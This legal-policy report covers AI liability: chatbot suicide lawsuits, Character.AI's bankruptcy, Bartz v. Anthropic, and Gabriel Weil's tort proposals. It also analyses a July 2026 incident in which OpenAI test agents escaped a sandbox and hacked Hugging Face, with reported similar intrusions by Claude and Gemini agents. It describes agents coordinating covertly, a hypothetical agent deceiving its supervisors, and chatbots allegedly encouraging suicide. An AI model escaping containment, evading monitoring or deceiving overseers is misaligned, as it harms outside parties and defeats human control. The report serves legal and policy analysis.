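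In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Garcia had not yet proved anything.

The defendants argued that they owed the boy no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Florida courts generally impose no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia's lawyers argued that control over the app was enough, but Conway noted that they had cited no authority for this. She found a duty on the broader ground that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. If other judges accept that reasoning, it would cover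 many AI products.

Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, so a publisher is not strictly liable for a book that inspires a crime. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff blamed its design for a car crash. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of an age check and the characters' human mannerisms, rather than the words and ideas in its conversations. She linked the design to Sewell's death by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Garcia would probably have found that link the hardest part to prove at a trial, since Sewell's parents had already taken him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

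The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called this result unfortunate. Since Conway left the question open, other companies can still raise this defence.

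Google stayed in the case on the theories that it had supplied a component of a defective product and that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute one. The law professor Eric Goldman worried that anyone who supplies a model for another company's product could now be strictly liable for whatever goes wrong (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The ruling is somewhat narrower. Conway relied on allegations that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and tailored its cloud services to the startup's needs, and she said that the startup's use of similar technology that Google had made public would not make Google a supplier. Even so, a developer that works closely with its business customers has reason to worry about liability.

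The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia replied that they had dominated the company so completely that the court should treat them and the company as one. Conway gave her time to gather evidence on this and let the founders raise their objection again later.

No higher court has reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Garcia settled with the company, Google and both founders. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of untested allegations. It may persuade other judges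 but does not bind them.

The lawsuit brought out some information, though less than Garcia wanted. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read her son's final messages but that she could not, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation and that OpenAI rushed the model, GPT-4o, to market. In its answer to the complaint that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. If a jury believes this, it could find that OpenAI did not legally cause his death, or it could reduce the damages to reflect his own part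 in what happened. The Raines can reply that the warnings did not work and that OpenAI could see this in its own records.

Other families have also sued OpenAI, and California's courts have assigned the cases to one judge in San Francisco, who will handle their common questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the first group, including Raine. The lawyers who asked for coordination described eight of the cases. Five concerned deaths and only two concerned minors, so most of those plaintiffs cannot rely on the special protection that courts give children. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families still fighting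 OpenAI in court that day, more than fifteen months after the Raines sued.

Two lawsuits involve a victim who was not a user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and both estates blame ChatGPT. The suit over Adams's death is in state court, and the one over Soelberg's is in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to pause the federal case, because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Adams's case will be a harder test of duty than Garcia's was, because Adams had never agreed to OpenAI's terms and her son's decision to attack her came between the chatbot and her death.

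Courts can occasionally act before anyone is hurt. Also in April, a woman told a San Francisco judge that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep it blocked and to send his chat logs to her lawyers within about a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She could get such a fast and specific order only because she knew who threatened her and which product he used, and the future victim of a flaw in an unreleased model knows neither.

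State governments have also begun suing. Eight attorneys general filed coordinated cases against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, the same week as five private complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over its social media products.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The announcement came nine months after the Garcia settlement. In early December a buyer bid over $32 million to win the company's platform at auction, subject to a judge's approval, according to Character.AI's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

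A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid injury claims generally stand behind secured lenders and the lawyers who run the bankruptcy, then share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. A buyer at this kind of auction can usually take the business free of old claims, so a product can stay on the market after the company that was liable for it is gone. In its auction notice, Character.AI said that its service would keep running and that users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

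A bankrupt AI company may be able to pay its creditors by selling users' conversations, which in a moral sense also belong to the users. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). A higher price for those chats would leave more money for creditors, including any injured users among them.

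Conway's ruling on Google may matter more in practice than her ruling on speech, because anyone who sues a company with little money needs a second defendant that has more. Garcia's complaint alleged that Google's 2024 deal would leave behind "a shell of a company". Future plaintiffs will not always have a defendant like Google. For example, if a small firm builds an agent on downloaded weights, the developer that published them may have had no dealings with the firm.

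### A copyright case that cost $1.5 billion

Existing law has already been very expensive for one frontier developer, in a case unrelated to safety. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. He then let the authors represent everyone in the same position. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files.

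Anthropic settled because of how the Copyright Act of 1976 sets damages. An owner of a registered copyright does not have to prove financial loss. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 works, the minimum comes to about $360 million and the maximum to about $72 billion, a sum that would have threatened the company's survival. Causation was also simple, because it depended only on whether Anthropic had downloaded a particular book.

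An old statute can therefore impose a heavy cost on a frontier developer, but this one did so because Congress had set damages for each violation in advance and one lawsuit could combine hundreds of thousands of violations. Personal injury law has neither feature, so the families suing OpenAI must each prove what happened in one person's conversations. The settlement was also less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that month, so the company could afford it. Although it gave developers a strong reason to buy the books they use, it gave them no reason to test their models more carefully.

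### How much care the law asks for

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, *P* stands for the reduction. Under the formula, companies should spend money on safety as long as each dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, which is roughly what an economist would recommend.

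In practice, courts apply the idea more narrowly. Weil gives the example of the driver of a large SUV who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects judges to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a capable model.

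Even when applied perfectly, the formula has a limit if the harm could exceed everything the defendant owns. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and must pay for any harm it causes, up to its full value.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss at 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $50 million |
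| Expected loss at 1 in 2,000 | $5 billion | $25 million |
| Value of halving the risk | $5 billion | $25 million |

Safety tests that halve the risk for $1 billion would benefit society far more than they cost, so a firm that skips them is careless by Hand's formula. Under strict liability, however, the tests would save the firm at most $25 million in expected liability. A firm that cared only about money would therefore skip them, and if the accident happened it would lose the lawsuit and go bankrupt. Under negligence, a firm that takes enough care owes nothing even if the accident occurs, so the tests could save it up to $50 million, but that is still only 1% of the benefit to society. Even a strictly liable firm worth $1 trillion would save only $500 million in expected liability by halving the risk, which is half the price of the tests.

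In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil describes the same problem: once a harm is large enough to ruin a company, the company has no financial reason to care if it gets larger. Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, such as conscience and the wish to stay alive, but the calculation shows that the threat of damages adds very little to those motives where the stakes are highest.

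### Weil's proposals

Weil has spent several years designing changes to tort law that would close this gap. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (30 October 2026), he called for three changes to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks and for the conduct of their systems. He described the mechanisms in detail in earlier work.

The first is strict liability. Weil would have judges treat the training and deployment of highly capable models as abnormally dangerous, so that an injured person would no longer have to prove carelessness. Developers would then have more reason to invent safer methods, because they would pay for every accident, not just those caused by falling below standard practice.

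Weil has also worked on a narrower rule. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities with fake emails and hides what it is doing. The user was not careless, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken, so perhaps nobody has to pay. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable for conduct by the agent that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. Because some torts depend on intent, judges and juries would presume that the agent had the state of mind they would infer in a human who acted the same way. The developer could try to rebut the presumption.

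Weil's boldest idea is punitive damages for near misses. Nobody can collect $10 trillion after a catastrophe, so he wants courts to charge for the risk earlier, when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse. For example, an AI system might run a clinical trial, deceive people into taking part and hide this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million altogether. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion to the damages, giving each participant another $20 million.

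Current law makes such a punitive award hard to win. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the developer in this example may not have acted with either. The award is also 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil acknowledges both obstacles but notes that some precedents support higher multiples.

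The last element is compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would bring a cautious outsider into the decision early, because an insurer would have to judge the risk before release. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor show enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) warns that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a company has little to insure against if nobody can sue it. Weil also told AXRP that existing policies stop at around $10 billion. Adding that to the $50 billion firm's assets would raise the value of halving the risk from $25 million to only $30 million.

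### Objections and replies

Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to govern AI through state liability rules. He believes the norms for responsible AI are still forming, judges and state governments lack technical expertise, and a patchwork of state rules would burden small developers most. In 2025 he supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

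Weil argues that if officials know little about AI, they are badly placed to write detailed safety rules, whereas liability leaves those decisions to the companies that know most. This is his best reply, but it assumes that companies will act on what they know, and the limited-assets problem makes that doubtful for the largest risks. He also argues that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state rules because it prescribes no procedures, so a developer has the same incentive everywhere. That would be true if every state adopted it, but if Rhode Island did and Texas did not, a developer's exposure would depend on where its victims lived. The developer could still run one safety programme for the whole country.

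Others worry that strict liability would slow useful innovation, since developers would pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefits they create. Weil answers that governments can subsidize those benefits directly and need not let companies injure people without compensating them. He adds that strict liability is simpler for courts, which would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technical field.

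It is much harder to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. In the clinical trial example, a jury that chose 0.02% instead of 0.2% would award $200 million instead of $2 billion, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that any regulator must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier, before the system has failed in a way that reveals the risk. Juries need only be right on average. But a single award could bankrupt a company, even if awards are right on average.

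The most serious difficulty, which Weil concedes, is that a catastrophe may come without a near miss. In his trial example the near miss has already happened, but a firm deciding whether to release a model does not know if there will be one. The $50 billion firm creates an expected loss of $10 billion. If there is a 10% chance that a near miss will expose the danger first, the award would have to be $100 billion for the firm's expected damages to equal that loss, which is more than the firm could pay. It could pay a large enough award only if the chance of a near miss were at least 20%. Weil also accepts that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk, and that damages do little about foreign developers or theft by a hostile state.

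Because of these limits, van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law as a stopgap until there is proper regulation and as a supplement afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use other rules to fill the gaps. The limited-assets example supports van der Merwe and colleagues for the very largest risks, because an official with the power to stop a release can do so whether or not the developer could pay for the harm. For harms that a company can pay for, such as most of those in the chatbot cases, Weil's argument is much stronger.

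Other proposals reduce or abandon the search for fault. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure, and creating no-fault funds that pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A fund would have spared Garcia a lawsuit, but it would do little to make companies careful unless each one's contribution depended on its own record. Immunity in return for audits would give officials information that often doesn't come out in lawsuits, but it would leave some victims with nothing.

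### What courts could change and what needs a statute

Judges created most tort law and can change much of it without waiting for legislators.

| Change | Could courts make it? |
|---|---|
| Treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous | Yes, though they rarely extend the category |
| Make developers pay for an agent's wrongful acts when no human was at fault | Perhaps, by analogy with employers, who pay for their employees' torts |
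| Allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness | Yes, where judges made that rule. In California, where most of the OpenAI cases are, a statute requires malice, oppression or fraud |
| Require insurance before deployment | No, this needs a statute |

State courts and legislatures must both stay within the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, so the near-miss proposal could fail even if a state adopted it.

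Courts are also slow, and most viable claims settle before judgment, as Garcia's did, so they set no precedent. Weil himself does not want to depend on judges. He thinks that expecting liability changes a company's behaviour more than paying an award does, and that only legislation can create that expectation before an accident. Such proposals before Congress include Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill, which would hold developers responsible even when they took reasonable care.

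## Computer crime and consumer protection law after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for millions of developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools.) A damages suit needs an injured party willing to bring it, and Hugging Face chose not to sue. Government lawyers took up the matter instead. They could use a computer crime statute that Congress wrote with human hackers in mind, and consumer protection laws that legislatures wrote mainly for companies that cheat their customers.

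### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful one that OpenAI had not released. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out through a software flaw and used stolen credentials and other methods to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company.

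Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together this timeline, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using internet access they should not have, and does not shut them down |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to a channel through which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Staff let the test continue |
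| 5–7 July | Another alert shows that agents have taken control of an internal system. OpenAI makes partial fixes and resumes the tests |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible, then announces it |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models, finding the last running copy on 29 July |

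Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the company counted about 17,000 separate actions, and puts the start a day later than Nguyen and colleagues do. The agents extracted files and exposed credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. But Ian Reynolds, the company's AI policy manager, said in August that they had read no datasets, models or other user records (MLex, 2026). The main known damage is therefore the cost of investigating and cleaning up.

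Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic checked its records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Two of the three had not noticed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic later raised its count to four incidents and that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked other companies. Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. OpenAI had disclosed neither incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

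### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal statute against hacking, allows the Justice Department to prosecute and victims to sue. Some elements of an offence would be easy to prove here. The Act covers any "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet, and nobody at Hugging Face had given the agents permission to enter its servers. It would be harder to prove the particular state of mind that each relevant offence also requires.

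| Provision | State of mind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorization | Obtaining information |
| (a)(4) | Knowing access with intent to defraud | Furthering the fraud and obtaining something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending code or commands, and intending damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access, and recklessness about damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access | Damage and loss |

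A human employee of OpenAI who did what the agents did could probably be convicted under subsection (a)(2). But an agent is not a legal person, and a company commits crimes only through the people who act for it. As far as anyone has shown, the people at OpenAI wanted the agents to stay in the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion.

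They think (a)(5)(B), the recklessness provision, could apply. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without a good reason. OpenAI's researchers told highly capable agents to look for software vulnerabilities, turned off safeguards and left the sandbox with one indirect link to the outside world. The researchers carried on after warnings in May, June and July. A jury could well find that reckless.

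However, the provision applies recklessness only to the damage. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage" as a result, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the access was intentional. Someone who ran a test very carelessly did not necessarily mean to enter Hugging Face's servers. Damage could also be hard to prove, because the Act defines it as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying a file may not count, although altering one would.

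Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support of liability. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread through university, military and other government computers much faster than he had expected and crashed many of them. He argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court disagreed and upheld his conviction, holding that "intentionally", in the version of the Act then in force, applied to the access and not to the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim to proceed over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. It ruled that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent, but did not decide whether Porsche was liable.

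Both cases give a prosecutor some help. They suggest that a person who starts a program can be responsible for harm that nobody planned, and *Morris* shows that this can apply even when the program runs without further instructions. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to update the car. OpenAI apparently did not want its agents to enter any outside system, so its lawyers could also cite both cases in its defence.

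A prosecutor might try to establish intent through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. By 7 July, OpenAI staff knew that agents had obtained internet access they should not have had and had taken over an internal system. If internal messages show that employees also expected break-ins at other companies and chose not to check, the argument for intent becomes credible. Without such messages it looks weak, because courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and the Supreme Court read this Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

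The emphasis on what employees knew also affects how companies behave. A developer that monitors its agents closely creates a record of warnings that prosecutors can use against it. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down each decision to weaken a safeguard, along with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. This record can rebut a charge of recklessness if the decisions were sensible, but it will be strong evidence for the prosecution if they were not.

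In June, Trump had ordered the attorney general to prioritize computer crimes that people commit with AI, but an executive order cannot change the elements of an offence. In early November, Nguyen and colleagues listed the official inquiries into the intrusion and mentioned no criminal inquiry.

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face could have brought some of these questions to court by suing OpenAI. The Act allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue for compensation, though the losses must usually reach $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring systems, so staff time alone would probably have met the threshold. But Hugging Face would have had to prove a violation, including that the access was intentional. The Act also bars suits over the negligent design of software. OpenAI would surely have argued that this bar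 covered a complaint about a flawed sandbox, and Hugging Face could have replied that its complaint was about how OpenAI ran the test.

Negligence would be an easier claim because it requires no intent. According to Newsroom America's summary, Gabriel Weil told MIT Technology Review that one could plausibly argue that OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and monitored it more closely. The facts resemble van der Merwe and colleagues' example of the escaped computer worm, but that worm damaged millions of machines, while Hugging Face mostly lost money and staff time. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that caused no injury or physical damage.

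Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the attack a crime but said that the company lacked the resources to sue. Instead he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. Victims generally have two years to sue under the Act, so Hugging Face could still do so until July 2028. Its decision is understandable, because the damages it could prove are small compared with the cost of suing one of the richest companies in the industry. Most victims of minor intrusions will face the same problem, even when the intrusion shows that something much worse could happen.

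### What counts as unfair or deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Every state has a similar statute, which its attorney general enforces. Under the federal test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. These laws are more promising than the computer crime statute because the agency does not have to prove intent in either case.

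Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, told MLex that a state could build a false-advertising case by comparing OpenAI's public statements about safety with its practices. California later took a similar approach in a complaint alleging that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure sandboxes, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

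A deception claim depends on what the company said. California would have to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead the public, and OpenAI can reply that people who use ChatGPT to plan a holiday do not care how it secures its research servers. Business customers that connect OpenAI's agents to their own systems have more reason to care. Relying on deception claims also gives developers a reason to avoid making promises about safety, since those that make none have little to fear from such claims. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit severe risks. Officials can then base a deception claim on the promises in that framework.

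An unfairness claim does not depend on promises, but it needs an injury to consumers. Alan Raul, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum and teaches at Harvard Law School, told MLex that it was a "stretch" to apply consumer protection law to an internal test that affected no consumers directly. He thought a creative lawyer could make the argument but a wise judge would reject it. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) partly answers his objection. A federal appeals court held an online cheque service liable for unfair practices because fraudsters had used it to draw on strangers' bank accounts, even though the victims had never been Neovi's customers. The case is more useful against Raul's point about customers than against his point about injury, because those victims lost money, whereas the agents read no user records at Hugging Face.

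State law may be more flexible than federal law. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a professor at Georgetown, told MLex that state consumer protection statutes are most flexible when an attorney general uses them, because the state does not have to tie its case to a particular consumer. Alabama's statute, for example, ends with a catch-all ban on any other "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" practice in trade or commerce. No court has decided whether an unreleased model in a research test is part of trade or commerce. States could reasonably argue that it is, because OpenAI tests models so that it can sell them.

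California added a claim for public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a state act against conduct that unreasonably endangers a whole community. State courts have interpreted it very broadly before. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, and the companies later settled for $305 million. That case involved a very large number of contaminated houses. Raul doubted that the Hugging Face intrusion was a good test of nuisance law because it caused so little obvious damage. California argues that the danger is what OpenAI's next test could do to anyone with a computer on the internet. If a court accepts this, nuisance law would apply before harm occurs, which is rare in the general law that applies to AI developers.

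### From subpoena to settlement

Consumer protection officials usually start with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, which they can issue before suing. A company that objects can negotiate or ask a judge to narrow the demand. If a company gives poor answers, the officials have to go to court to enforce the subpoena, which can take months.

The FTC and state attorneys general can also sue for money and for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The FTC has limited power to obtain money. For a first offence it can generally get an order but no fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped it from recovering consumers' money through its main route to federal court. Most state attorneys general can seek penalties for a first offence. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts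 violations. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counts each person who saw a misleading statement, and a million Californians saw it, the maximum is $2.5 billion.

Most cases of this kind end in a settlement, which can contain detailed promises that a court will enforce. Facebook, for instance, accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. A settlement with OpenAI could set rules that no legislature has passed, covering sandboxes, monitoring and outside audits. Those rules would bind only OpenAI, and lawyers would draft them while negotiating the end of a lawsuit.

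If a case doesn't settle, the officials need to know exactly what to ask for. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data security programme, because the company could not tell what it had to do. An order requiring OpenAI to use "adequate" safeguards could fail for the same reason. To write a more specific order, the state would need a technical standard for testing dangerous models, and the industry has not yet agreed on one.

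### Where the investigations stand

The first formal demand came on 3 August, when Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states in calling for transparency from OpenAI, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). All 15 attorneys general were Republicans. Their letter told the company to keep every document relating to the intrusion and said that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. A letter alone cannot force a company to comply, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one risks serious penalties in a later lawsuit.

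Alabama, which had signed the letter, went further on 21 August by issuing a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings. Montana also opened an investigation.

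California had an advantage because OpenAI is based there, but its investigation seems to have gone badly. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco, asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The lawsuit may reveal what the subpoenas did not, because each side can demand evidence from the other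 before trial.

Florida has made the most ambitious request. When the intrusion happened, the state was already suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names Altman personally along with five OpenAI entities. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

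On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked that court for a temporary injunction while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. Uthmeier also wants the chatbot to stop using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. He cites the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents as evidence, including attempts to hack US government websites. He argues that OpenAI's leaders, by calling for a slowdown themselves, have asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

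Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an online tracker entry, lists the motion as under deliberation since the day of filing. Uthmeier will probably find it hard to win in full. A court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Altman's public support for slowing down is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is not an admission that the company broke Florida law. The case is in rural Highlands County, in central Florida, where a judge may hesitate to control research in California that affects customers worldwide. The requests about minors and misleading safety claims are much closer to routine consumer protection cases.

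| Investigator | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa | Letter of 3 August, with no court order behind it |
| Alabama | Subpoena of 21 August |
| Montana | Investigation, still listed as open in early November |
| Florida | Motion of 28 September, under deliberation |
| FTC | Inquiry, still listed as open in early November |
| US Senate subcommittee | Inquiry under Senator Josh Hawley, still listed as open in early November |
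| California | Lawsuit of 16 November |

Little is public about the FTC's inquiry. Nguyen and colleagues cite a New York Times report of 30 September that describes an investigation covering both Anthropic and OpenAI. Members of the House have separately asked both companies for their incident logs. The suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, not the intrusion.

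### Why OpenAI apparently had no duty to report

Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", but only California's SB 53 was in force in July. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, who doubt that it covers the intrusion.

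| What the statute covers | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury | No theft of weights, and no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Far below the threshold |
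| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

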